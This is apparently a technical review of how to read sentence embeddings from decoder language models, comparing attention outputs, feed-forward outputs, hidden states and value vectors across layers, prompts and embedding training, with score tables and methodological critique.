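Full whitening is risky for attention outputs. At layer 15 of LLaMA-3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of the singular values of attention outputs were no more than 1% of the largest, while all those of feed-forward outputs and the residual stream were above 1%. Whitening would enlarge the weak attention directions at least a hundredfold relative to the strongest one, and much of what they contain may be noise. A fairer test would keep the same number of leading directions for each kind of vector and whiten only those.

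Dropping the first token is the simplest control when averaging over tokens, but it may not be enough. LLaMA-2 7B also has massive activations at the first full stop, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes other sinks in certain models that behave differently from the one at the start. Scaling every token vector to the same length before averaging limits the influence of such tokens at any position.

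Lin and colleagues ran something close to such a control on a decoder when they deleted language directions from PromptEOL hidden states. Their gains suggest that a linear correction can recover a good deal of performance without changing the read-out point.

Applying the same corrections to $h_L$, $A_L$ and $F_L$ on the same sentences would show how much of $A_L$'s lead comes from vector size and spread. If the lead disappeared, the final hidden state would hold the same content in a badly scaled form, which users could fix with a matrix computed once. If the lead remained, the feed-forward sublayers would have to be changing the vector in a way that depends on the sentence, for instance by pushing it towards one particular next word.

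## Which layers to read or sum

A sentence vector depends on two choices: which component to read, and how deep in the model to read it. Comparing $A_L$ with the final hidden state can mix them up. If the last layer is a poor place to read hidden states, beating $h_L$ is partly a win over that layer. The decomposition holds at every depth $l$,

$$h_l = h_0 + A_l + F_l$$

so both the hidden state and the two sums can stop before the last layer.

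### Intermediate layers on 32 tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored the hidden states of every layer on 32 English tasks from MTEB. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Nine of the tasks were STS sets, and the rest were classification, clustering, reranking and pair classification, with no retrieval tasks.

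In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement from using the best layer ranged from 2% to 16%, and that layer was often near the middle of the model. These gains are slightly overstated because the best layer was chosen by its test scores.

Skean and colleagues propose that the middle layers have discarded noise but still hold what a task needs, while the last layer is too specialised to the pretraining objective. They support this with a dip in the entropy of Pythia's token vectors halfway through the model, the pattern behind compression valleys. They also tested five image models. Accuracy kept rising towards the last layers in four of them, but in the fifth, AIM, it peaked in the middle. AIM was trained to predict the next image patch, much as a decoder predicts the next token.

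There is better support for the idea that the last layer is specialised than for the idea that compression is useful. Skean and colleagues report better results from intermediate layers in all their architectures, including BERT, whose vectors show little compression. The entropy dip may mostly reflect the huge vector of the first token. When Skean and colleagues measured attention and feed-forward outputs on their own, they found only mild compression. Entropy fell sharply once these outputs were added to the residual stream, which carries the first token's vector.

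### The best layer under one-word prompts

In the ReverseEOL experiments of June 2026, Lin and colleagues read hidden states at different layers of LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, using PromptEOL and Pretended CoT. The last layer was again a poor choice on STS, but the best results came from layers well past the middle. The second-to-last layer was the best or very close to it.

The prompt probably explains most of the difference. PromptEOL makes the next token a summary of the sentence, so the later layers can keep processing the sentence's meaning. Only the final step, from a summary to one particular word, should then do much harm. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found in the last feed-forward sublayer of Qwen2.5-VL.

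It also takes several layers for the last token to collect content from the sentence, which favours reading it at a later layer. But the two studies used different models, and 23 of the 32 tasks in the first were not STS. Scoring one model at every layer, with and without the prompt, would separate these causes.

### Token Prepending and Contrastive Prompting

Two training-free methods change how the model processes a prompt and then read a hidden state before the last layer. Lin and colleagues describe one of them, Token Prepending, as taking the last token's vector from one layer and putting it in front of the next layer's input. This lets earlier tokens attend to a summary of the whole text, much as KV-Embedding's re-routing does.

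Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering*, instead try to subtract what is unimportant in a sentence:

1. The model reads the sentence in an auxiliary prompt that asks for its "irrelevant information" in one word. It runs only as far as an early layer, the fifth for PromptEOL. There the method saves the last token's mixture of value vectors, $z^{\text{aux}}$, before the output projection.
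2. The model reads the sentence in the normal prompt up to the same layer, which gives $z^{\text{nor}}$.
3. The method replaces $z^{\text{nor}}$ with the difference $\Delta = z^{\text{nor}} - z^{\text{aux}}$, after adjusting its length. One version multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$. The other restores the original length:

$$\hat z = \Delta\,\frac{\lVert z^{\text{nor}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

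4. The model continues as usual, and the sentence vector is the last token's hidden state at layer 27 or 31, depending on the prompt.

If $z^{\text{nor}} = (3, 4)$ and $z^{\text{aux}} = (3, 1)$, subtracting the second from the first gives $(0, 3)$, which removes the content that both prompts share. Restoring the original length of 5 gives $(0, 5)$.

Cheng and colleagues give the sentence "It is the first named storm to develop in the Caribbean in December" as one example. With the Knowledge prompt, LLaMA-2 7B's most likely next token was "It" before the subtraction and "Dec" after it.

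They also tried the subtraction at other places in the layer. On the STS-B development set, it raised the score by 0.78 points inside attention, 0.70 on the hidden state and 0.10 on the feed-forward output.

The table compares average STS scores for LLaMA-2 7B. AlignedWVA reads attention outputs, and the other rows all read hidden states.

| Method | PromptEOL | Pretended CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 70.11 | 72.10 |
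| Layer 27 | 74.88 | 77.23 |
| Contrastive Prompting | 75.27 | 77.45 |
| Token Prepending | 77.19 | 77.54 |
| AlignedWVA | 77.91 | 79.80 |

The choice of layer accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain from Contrastive Prompting with PromptEOL. Cheng and colleagues report an improvement of 5.24 points over a published PromptEOL score of 70.03, which closely matches the last-layer score in the table. But they take their vectors from layer 27, where plain PromptEOL already scores 74.88 in the tests by Lin and colleagues. That leaves about 0.4 points for the subtraction, close to the gains of 0.59 and 0.42 that Cheng and colleagues report for Pretended CoT and Knowledge.

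Lin and colleagues warn that earlier studies often compared methods at different layers. In their own tests, which used the same layer throughout, adding either method to PromptEOL changed the average score over 32 MTEB datasets by −0.5 to +2.0 points on three models.

### How much of attention's lead remains

On LLaMA-2 7B, AlignedWVA's lead over the hidden state shrinks when the hidden state comes from layer 27 instead of the last layer. About two fifths of the lead remains with PromptEOL, and a third with Pretended CoT.

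Token Prepending reduces the lead from about 3 points to 2.26 with Pretended CoT and 0.72 with PromptEOL, assuming the published 77.19 used PromptEOL, as it probably did. But Token Prepending changes the vectors inside the model, and a user could read attention outputs from the changed model too. The unmodified hidden state at layer 27 is therefore the better comparison for judging where to read from the model.

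Attention outputs no longer lead on Qwen2.5 7B. Lin and colleagues report 75.35 for PromptEOL at the second-to-last layer, while Zheng and colleagues report 74.36 at the last layer and 74.74 for attention outputs. The 0.6-point difference between Lin's score and Zheng's score for attention outputs is too small, across two laboratories, to show that hidden states are better in this model.

Qwen3 matters more because attention outputs have their largest leads there. Lin and colleagues tested only its 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version, which routes each token through a few of many feed-forward networks. Its hidden states scored 67.43 at the second-to-last layer with Pretended CoT. Zheng and colleagues report 65.79 for the last layer of Qwen3 8B with the same prompt, and 71.86 for its attention outputs. Qwen3's hidden states may therefore still score below its attention outputs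 when read one layer earlier, although the two models differ in size and design.

Different evaluation software could also shift these scores. Lin and colleagues say that the PromptEOL code they used and MTEB's code give inconsistent STS results. The effect may be small, since the two papers list 47.06 and 46.96 for mean-pooled hidden states of LLaMA-2 7B, and a 0.1-point difference could not explain a three-point lead.

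### One attention layer or the sum

Zheng and colleagues used DySem to score the attention output of each layer, $a_l$, and the sum of attention outputs up to that layer, $A_l$. On Qwen3 8B instruct, with translated prompts and vectors averaged over translations, the best single layer scored 76.43 and the best sum scored 80.09. The table shows how many points the best sum gained over the best single layer in each setting where they give a figure.

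| Prompt and vector | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt, source vector | 4.97 | 4.50 |
| English prompt, mean vector | 2.31 | 3.29 |
| Translated prompt, source vector | 5.17 | 4.21 |
| Translated prompt, mean vector | – | 3.66 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that meaning is spread over many layers. Summing can also cancel content that is peculiar to one layer, as in this invented case, where sentences $x$ and $y$ mean the same and $z$ means something else:

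| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| y | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| z | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| cos(x, y) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cos(x, z) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each layer alone puts $x$ closer to $z$ than to $y$, but summing the layers correctly puts $x$ closer to $y$. Averaging over translations should cancel some of the same noise that summing does, which may be why summing helps less when the vectors are already averages.

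Stopping the sum before the last layer may also improve scores. On LLaMA-2 7B with English prompts and source vectors, the best $A_l$ scored 80.99 on STS-B and 77.12 on SICK-R. The main DySem results, which always use the full $A_L$, were 80.67 and 74.75. On Qwen3 8B instruct, with translated prompts and mean vectors, stopping at the best depth appears to add about a point on each dataset.

Qwen3's best average in the depth test, 80.09, is slightly below the full sum's 80.16 in the main results, so the two can't have used identical settings. Still, these figures suggest that a comparison would be unfair to attention outputs if it picked the best layer only for the hidden state.

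### Value vectors by depth

When a method averages value vectors without a prompt, layer depth matters much more for some tasks than for others. Zhang and colleagues tested value aggregation over different parts of LLaMA-2 7B. The STS and retrieval columns each show the average of their scores on three datasets.

| Layers, by depth | All 14 tasks | STS | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 42.40 | 63.8 | 21.6 |
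| 20–50% | 42.13 | 62.0 | 21.4 |
| 50–85% | 51.81 | 66.8 | 41.1 |
| 85–100% | 49.42 | 63.8 | 38.9 |
| All layers | 50.07 | 65.6 | 38.3 |
| Layers 20–27 | 52.25 | 66.8 | 42.1 |

On STS, value vectors from the first fifth of the model score as well as those from the last 15%, and only three points below the best band. Vectors this early contain little context, so most of the STS score may come from which words the sentences contain. Retrieval scores almost double in the second half of the model.

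This pattern doesn't necessarily apply to AlignedWVA. Value aggregation averages over every token, so even the first layer covers the whole sentence, whereas an attention output at the last token depends on how well that token's representation at that depth directs attention to the relevant tokens.

### Rules for choosing layers

The simplest rule is to read from a fixed depth. Lin and colleagues use the second-to-last layer for every model except LLaMA-2 7B. This rule needs no labelled data, but the best layer can differ between prompts. In LLaMA-2 7B, Cheng and colleagues found that layer 27 was best for the Pretended CoT prompt and layer 31 for the Knowledge prompt.

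Validation data can also be used to choose the layer. Cheng and colleagues used the STS-B development set to choose the constant $\alpha$ and the layer for the subtraction, and they recommend using validation data to choose the output layer too. Zhang and colleagues scored value vectors from each layer on datasets for five kinds of task. They kept the layers that did well on retrieval, which they considered the hardest task, and dropped those that repeatedly did badly on the other tasks.

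Some rules for choosing layers use unlabelled text. For KV-Embedding, Tang and Yang chose layers by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. They used this rule to choose where to re-route keys and values, not where to read the sentence vector.

Skean and colleagues tested measures that could help choose which layer to read. Some measure how similar a layer's vectors are for two copies of a text, each with its own added typing errors. In Pythia 410M, these measures tracked task performance closely from layer to layer. But any two quantities that change smoothly with depth can correlate strongly, and the measures that worked best for Pythia were not the best for BERT.

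With labelled data, one can also choose a combination of layers. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, add one layer at a time. For each candidate layer $\ell$, their method removes what the chosen layers already contain and predicts the remaining error in the labels from the rest. It then adds the layer with the lowest score:

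$$\mathrm{Score}(\ell) = \mathrm{Loss}_\ell + \alpha(1-\mathrm{Iso}_\ell) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Red}_\ell - \eta\,\mathrm{Tri}_\ell$$

$\mathrm{Loss}$ is the prediction error, $\mathrm{Iso}$ measures how evenly the layer's vectors spread over all directions, and $\mathrm{Red}$ measures overlap with the chosen layers. $\mathrm{Tri}$, used only for classification, measures how far apart the class centres are. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each part.

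The penalty for overlap makes sense for hidden states, since those from neighbouring layers differ only by what a single layer adds. But the method trains a predictor for a particular task, so it would need adapting to produce a general sentence vector for STS.

### Tuning on the test

Choosing a layer by its test score makes a method look better than it is. The standard error of a correlation $\rho$ over $n$ pairs is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$. For $\rho = 0.75$ and the 1,379 test pairs of STS-B, that is 0.012, or 1.2 points. If 32 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 2.4 points too high. The true bias should be much smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and make similar errors.

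Uneven tuning is a bigger danger, as the Contrastive Prompting result shows. A method that uses a carefully chosen layer can appear to beat a baseline that uses the last layer.

Another risk is overlap between the data used to choose layers and the data used for testing. Zhang and colleagues chose layers using data separate from their own test sets, but that data included the STS15 test set, on which Zheng and colleagues later scored AlignedWVA. If Zheng and colleagues kept the same layers, the overlap could have slightly raised AlignedWVA's STS15 score, though Zhang and colleagues chose the layers mainly by retrieval results.

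### Each component at its own best depth

The missing control is a comparison of $A_l$, $F_l$ and $h_l$, each at its own best depth. Zheng and colleagues varied the depth of attention outputs, but they took all three vectors from the last layer in their three-way test, where attention outputs did best in 61 of 70 comparisons. Lin and colleagues varied the depth of hidden states but did not test attention outputs. Zhang and colleagues compared values with hidden states from the same layers, but they used no prompt and included the first token in the average.

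Their average also weights the layers differently from a sum of outputs. Averaging the hidden states of all $L$ layers gives

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}h_l = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{L-l+1}{L}\,(a_l+f_l)$$

because the output of an early layer is part of every later hidden state. In a three-layer model, the first layer's outputs get a weight of 1, the second's 2/3 and the third's 1/3. For AlignedWVA on layers 20 to 27, a closer match is the difference between two hidden states:

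$$h_{27}-h_{19} = (A_{27}-A_{19}) + (F_{27}-F_{19})$$

This difference covers the same layers with equal weights and differs from the attention sum only by the feed-forward outputs.

The full control would take little compute, because one pass through a 32-layer model yields all 96 vectors for a sentence. An experimenter could choose a depth for each of the three kinds of vector on the STS-B development set and score the vectors on test sets that share no pairs with it. If $h_l$ then scored as well as $A_l$, the advantage of attention outputs would come mainly from avoiding the last layer. If $h_l$ still scored lower, earlier feed-forward outputs would also be making the sentence vector worse. $F_l$ might also improve without the last few layers.

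## Other tasks and models trained for embedding

STS measures only how similar two sentences are. Search engines, topic grouping and classifiers use sentence vectors in other ways, and most of them rely on models given extra training to produce embeddings. Attention outputs also do better than final hidden states on these other tasks, but training for embedding removes most of the difference between value vectors and hidden states.

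### Results by kind of task

The table breaks down Zhang and colleagues' results on 14 MTEB tasks. The averages are calculated from their scores on individual datasets. "Attention outputs" refers to AlignedWVA, and MetaEOL combines hidden states from eight prompts.

| Model and vector | Retrieval | Clustering | Classification | Reranking | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, values, no prompt | 42.1 | 31.1 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
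| LLaMA-2 7B, hidden state, PromptEOL | 17.5 | 25.0 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 76.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, hidden states, MetaEOL | 26.3 | 32.5 | 60.5 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, attention outputs, PromptEOL | 34.3 | 27.8 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 78.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, attention outputs, FutureEOL | 38.8 | 30.5 | 71.3 | 59.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, values, no prompt | 41.3 | 27.8 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, hidden state, PromptEOL | 11.7 | 24.9 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 69.5 |
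| Qwen3 8B, hidden states, MetaEOL | 30.4 | 31.0 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, attention outputs, PromptEOL | 40.5 | 37.8 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, attention outputs, FutureEOL | 46.0 | 35.4 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 76.1 |

With PromptEOL, attention outputs beat the final hidden state on all five kinds of task in both models, and in 26 of the 28 comparisons on single datasets. The hidden state scores higher in the other two, both on LLaMA-2, by less than 0.3 points. The lead of attention outputs is much larger on retrieval (17 and 29 points) than on STS (1.7 and 9.4). Some of it may come from the choice of layers, because the hidden states are from the last layer, while Zhang and colleagues chose the layers for attention outputs mainly by retrieval scores. Two of the three retrieval test collections also supplied data for that choice, though from separate splits. For unprompted values,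 choosing layers this way adds only two points on LLaMA-2 retrieval over using the second half of the layers.

Unprompted values also beat prompted hidden states on retrieval, by 11 to 16 points even when the hidden states come from eight prompts. A one-word summary is a poor basis for search because it can fit too many documents. In SciFact, one of the retrieval sets, the task is to find scientific abstracts that support or refute a claim, and "cancer" could summarize many abstracts in a medical collection. Prompted hidden states do better than unprompted values on STS, and MetaEOL also does better on clustering.

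The classification column is misleading, because one of its three datasets, SprintDuplicateQuestions, tests whether two support questions are duplicates. Values score 76.0 on it with LLaMA-2 and 81.3 with Qwen3, while PromptEOL hidden states score 26.1 and 36.5. On the other two datasets, which sort banking questions by purpose and short messages by emotion, PromptEOL hidden states lead values by 3.8 points on LLaMA-2 and 2.6 on Qwen3. Values therefore do better than prompted hidden states where small details or particular words identify the right text, but worse where a broad label is enough.

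Averaged over the same layers as the values and without a prompt, LLaMA-2's raw hidden states score 0.26 on SciFact, where the values score 54.58. But on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to a given argument, the hidden states surprisingly do slightly better than the values, scoring 47.51 against 45.76. Qwen3 shows almost the same contrast. A likely reason is that SciFact compares short claims with long abstracts, so the huge vector of the first token affects their averages very differently. In ArguAna, both texts are full arguments, so the vector should distort their averages more evenly.

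### DySem on retrieval and clustering

Zheng and colleagues also tested DySem outside STS, on two retrieval datasets (SciFact and ArguAna) and on grouping newsgroup posts by topic. They compared it only with AlignedWVA, so we can't tell from their test whether attention outputs beat hidden states on these tasks. The third column below gives the best AlignedWVA scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the same datasets, with either of their two prompts.

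| Model and task | AlignedWVA, Zheng | AlignedWVA, Zhang's best | DySem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, retrieval | 44.88 | 45.54 | 46.10 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, clustering | 33.82 | 33.82 | 43.83 |
| Qwen3 8B, retrieval | 44.89 | 52.93 | 49.08 |
| Qwen3 8B, clustering | 44.51 | 48.04 | 44.63 |

DySem scores higher than the baseline in all four comparisons in Zheng and colleagues' own test, but on Qwen3 it scores lower than the better published results in both. Only the ten-point gain in clustering on LLaMA-2 clearly remains against published scores. The test may also have used different prompts for DySem and the baselines, since both clustering baselines equal Zhang and colleagues' FutureEOL scores to two decimal places, while DySem's main experiments use PromptEOL.

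DySem is also difficult to use for clustering because it picks a new set of coordinates for every pair of texts, while the usual clustering methods need one fixed vector per text. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it for clustering, but they say it is mainly meant for comparing two texts rather than producing a good vector for a single one.

### Pooled key-value caches

While a decoder generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this cache could supply sentence vectors without extra computation. They joined the keys and values of Llama-3.1 8B instruct, averaged them over tokens, heads and layers, and scaled the result to length 1. They compared these vectors with Google's dedicated embedding model, gemini-embedding-001,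 on four MTEB classification tasks. An appendix adds hidden states and random vectors as baselines.

| Dataset | Key-value cache | Hidden states | Random vectors | Gemini Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon counterfactuals | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.522 | 0.882 |
| DBpedia | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.948 |
| Financial news | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.327 | 0.886 |
| Tweet topics | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.159 | 0.711 |

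Xing and colleagues give three reasons why the dedicated model does much better. First, pretraining prepares keys and values for next-token prediction rather than contrastive comparison, so the vectors spread unevenly over the available directions. Second, keys and values belong to particular tokens and positions, so any way of pooling them into a sentence vector is makeshift. Third, each head has far fewer dimensions than the hidden state, which leaves less room to tell texts apart.

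The last problem comes partly from their own method. They average over heads, which leaves only 256 numbers and mixes coordinates that have no common meaning, whereas Zhang and colleagues join the heads end to end. Including the keys may also have hurt, since keys did worse than values on every kind of task in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

Results in the appendix cast doubt on the test. The cache and the hidden states have the same accuracy to four decimal places on all four datasets, which is very unlikely for two different kinds of vector. The code may have scored the same vectors twice, although Xing and colleagues take the match as a sign that the choice between cache and hidden states matters little. On the two-class Amazon task, both also do worse than random vectors. The results are therefore weak evidence about read-out points, and the Gemini column mostly shows how much a model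 gains from training for the task.

The cache was also of limited use for deciding when a model should reason at length. Xing and colleagues trained a small classifier on it to make this decision for Qwen3 8B. On 500 maths problems, the version that can switch in the middle of an answer got 57.8% right with 727 tokens per problem, compared with 56.8% and 616 tokens when the model never reasoned at length.

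### A step of contrastive training

Engineers often train models for embedding by applying the InfoNCE loss to whole texts, so that related texts get more similar vectors than unrelated ones.

Suppose that a query has the vector $(3, 1, 0)$, a related text $(3, 0.8, 0.6)$ and an unrelated text $(3, 0, 1)$. The first coordinate is the same for all three and carries no meaning. The query's cosine is 0.98 with the related text and 0.90 with the unrelated one. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss is

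$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{0.98/0.1}}{e^{0.98/0.1}+e^{0.90/0.1}} = -\log 0.69 = 0.37$$

The loss falls when the first cosine rises or the second falls, in both cases at a rate of $(1-0.69)/0.1 = 3.1$ per unit of cosine. Each training step backpropagates these slopes through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. If many such steps shrink the shared coordinate from 3 to 1, the cosines become 0.90 and 0.50. The related text's share rises from 0.69 to 0.98, and the loss drops to 0.02. The loss drops even though both cosines have fallen, because it depends on the gap between them, which has grown from 0.08 to 0.40.

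In this procedure, an engineer can calculate the loss from the vector at any read-out point, not only from hidden states. Training will then reduce whatever makes that vector a poor guide to which texts are related.

*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly a decoder model can be trained for embedding. The method removes the causal mask and briefly trains the model to predict masked words, so that it learns to use context from both sides. In the contrastive step that follows, the model processes each sentence twice with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so produces two slightly different vectors. These two vectors are the related pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the unrelated texts. The sentence vector is the average of the last layer's hidden states.

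On the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, the contrastive step raised the average over 56 MTEB datasets from 45.70 to 55.36. Retrieval gained most, from 19.86 to 36.75, while STS rose from 66.74 to 76.41 and classification only from 67.94 to 71.57. The step took about three hours on one GPU and used unlabelled Wikipedia sentences, which the model had probably seen in pretraining. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to build sentence vectors rather than gaining new knowledge. Much of the content was therefore probably already in the model, in a form that cosine similarity didn't pick up.

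On STS, a good untrained read-out can match a model trained for embedding. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 75.92 for LLM2Vec on LLaMA-2 7B over their seven test sets, two points below the training-free AlignedWVA.

### Fine-tuning values and hidden states alike

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether value vectors still outperform hidden states after training. They fine-tuned each model twice on 1,024,000 examples with the same contrastive loss. Both runs applied LoRA at the same places in the model, training small added matrices instead of the full weights. The runs differed only in how they computed the embedding. One averaged value vectors over tokens and layers, and the other averaged the last layer's hidden states over tokens.

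| Model and read-out | Numbers per vector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, values | 4,096 | 50.94 | 62.14 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, hidden states | 4,096 | 40.46 | 61.28 |
| Qwen3 8B, values | 1,024 | 49.35 | 60.79 |
| Qwen3 8B, hidden states | 4,096 | 28.03 | 61.42 |

(The untrained values come from the second half of the layers. The untrained hidden states use position weighting, which the trained versions do not, so the first column of scores is only a rough baseline.)

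Before training, values led by 10 points on LLaMA-2 and 21 on Qwen3. After training, they led by 0.86 on LLaMA-2 and trailed by 0.63 on Qwen3. About half of that 0.86-point lead comes from one dataset for ranking scientific papers by relevance. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

For a large search index, Qwen3's values may still be the better choice because they need only a quarter of the storage. Training only the attention sublayers, with less than a quarter of the trainable parameters, lowered value pooling's scores only slightly, to 61.25 on LLaMA-2 and 60.30 on Qwen3.

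### Embedding models trained on hidden states

Hidden states perform better than averaged values in models already trained for embedding. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in three models that had been trained to produce vectors from hidden states.

| Model | Hidden states | Values |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, LLaMA-2 7B | 66.11 | 64.21 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 68.43 | 66.46 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.97 | 70.89 |

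The hidden states lead by about two points in all three models. Vector width can't be the main reason, because value vectors and hidden states have the same number of entries in the first two models. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, value vectors trail the hidden states most on retrieval, by 4.7 points, although retrieval was their best task before embedding training. The simplest explanation is that this training improved the read-out point its loss used. The ranking before embedding training is therefore a result of pretraining, not a fixed property of the transformer architecture.

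Training on hidden states nevertheless improved the value vectors, even though the loss was not computed on them directly. LLaMA-2's score with value vectors rose from 50.94 to 64.21. Hidden states are built partly from mixtures of value vectors, so better hidden states require better value vectors. None of these tests includes attention outputs, so a trained model's $A_L$ could do better or worse than its averaged value vectors.

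Developers of embedding models have continued to use hidden states. *Pooling and Attention* (Tang and Yang, 2024) lists six leading decoder-based models, all of which take their embeddings from the last layer. Two use the vector of an end-of-text token, three average over tokens, and NV-Embed uses a trainable pooling layer. Zheng and colleagues also classify Qwen3-Embedding and Gemini Embedding, two of the models that researchers use as references in 2026, as hidden-state models. *From Semantics to Style* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) takes embeddings from the last token of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

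No way of pooling hidden states is best for every task either. In the 2024 study, Tang and Yang trained Mistral 7B on the same 1.4 million examples with five designs. One design used bidirectional attention and a trainable layer that combined hidden states from all depths. It scored higher than the plain last token by 1.7 points on STS and 2.3 on retrieval, but lower by 1.4 points on classification and 2.5 on clustering. All four differences were statistically significant.

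*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* adds evidence on how training changes hidden states but doesn't test attention or feed-forward outputs. The encoders' lead over decoders disappeared when the decoder had extensive pretraining. Among English models with a billion parameters, the encoder averaged 54.77, the matching decoder 52.93 and a decoder pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens 57.56. In the pretrained decoder, the correlation with human similarity ratings on STS-B rose from 0.39 to 0.84 within the first 100 steps of contrastive training.

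The same paper shows how closely a model adapts to the pooling used in training. Its models were trained with mean pooling, and taking the embedding from the last token instead lowered their average score by 23 to 26 points. In the Qwen3-Embedding models, switching from the last token's hidden state to attention values averaged over all tokens lowered the score by only about two points, even though this also changed the pooling. Perhaps last-token training improves the values at every position because the last token has to collect its content from them, whereas mean pooling never requires any single token to represent the whole text.

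Training also seems to remove some of the distortions that make untrained hidden states hard to compare. In the trained models, no coordinate accounted for more than 0.5% of total variance, and deleting the eight most variable ones changed STS correlations by at most 0.002. If attention outputs do better largely because their geometry is less distorted, this could explain why the similar advantage of values almost vanishes after training. Consistent with this, Yamauchi and Aizawa found that the last layer of an encoder trained for embedding was the best one for STS-B and SICK, whereas Skean and colleagues found better results in intermediate layers of ordinary BERT.

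### What similarity ratings miss

A rating from 0 to 5 combines every kind of difference between two sentences in one number, and negation may change that number only moderately. For example, Cer and colleagues' pair about a girl in the water with and without goggles got a human score of 3.0. Vectors that ignored the difference would give this pair too high a similarity score, but people still rated the sentences as fairly similar.

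Role reversals, such as the man carrying the dog and the dog carrying the man, get low ratings but may be too rare to affect the total much. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pairs are role reversals and a model ranks each of them 650 places too high. By the formula for Spearman correlation, this lowers the score by about $6 \times 10 \times 650^2/1{,}000^3 = 0.025$, or 2.5 points. A model could therefore fail completely on who did what to whom and still score above 90. The loss is about as large as the gap between attention outputs and well-chosen hidden states on LLaMA-2 7B, so an STS average can't show whether one of them is better at such pairs.

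Yamauchi and Aizawa tested these finer distinctions on 21 datasets. They kept an embedding model fixed and trained a small linear layer on top for each dataset. With a BERT-based model, the layer for Quora questions separated duplicates from other pairs with a score of 0.885, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On PAWS-Wiki, whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in word order and meaning, the best score was 0.699.

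Results from the model's first layer suggest why. Vectors from this layer, which has had little chance to combine words, reached 0.777 on the Quora questions but only 0.488 on PAWS-Wiki. On STS-B they reached a Spearman correlation of 0.760, compared with 0.891 at the last layer. A model can thus get most of the way on STS-B with information that is of no use for PAWS-Wiki. (These layers had training data from the same datasets, so their scores aren't comparable with those of training-free methods.)

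The datasets also differ in what counts as similar. In examples printed by Zheng and colleagues, an STS-B pair about a girl styling her hair and a girl brushing her hair gets 2.5, while a SICK-R pair gets 4.5 although "kids" becomes "boys" and "an old man" becomes "a man". The R stands for relatedness, which is broader than similarity. Yamauchi and Aizawa illustrate relatedness with a sentence about a lemon tree next to a house and another about a boy who enjoys reading under the lemon tree. The two are closely related but describe different things. In other collections, similarity depends on whether two forum posts would need the same answer.

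These differences may matter less in practice than they seem to. Yamauchi and Aizawa compared the linear layers trained on the various similarity and paraphrase datasets and found that, in the BERT-based model, the layers' scores for the same pairs correlated above 0.9. The datasets may share one notion of meaning, or the layers may have failed to learn what is special about each dataset and relied on a common measure such as shared vocabulary, which Yamauchi and Aizawa think happened in some cases.

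Style is more clearly separate from similarity. Layers trained on similarity ratings did badly at recognising features such as toxicity or emotional tone. For toxicity, layer 9 of 24 gave the best accuracy (0.917) and the last layer the worst (0.827), a drop that an STS score would not show.

None of the comparisons between hidden states, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs includes PAWS-Wiki or a similar test. Attention outputs could do well there, since attention weights can distinguish who carries from who is carried. But they could do worse than on STS if telling the roles apart depends on combinations that feed-forward sublayers compute at the last token, which $A_L$ excludes.
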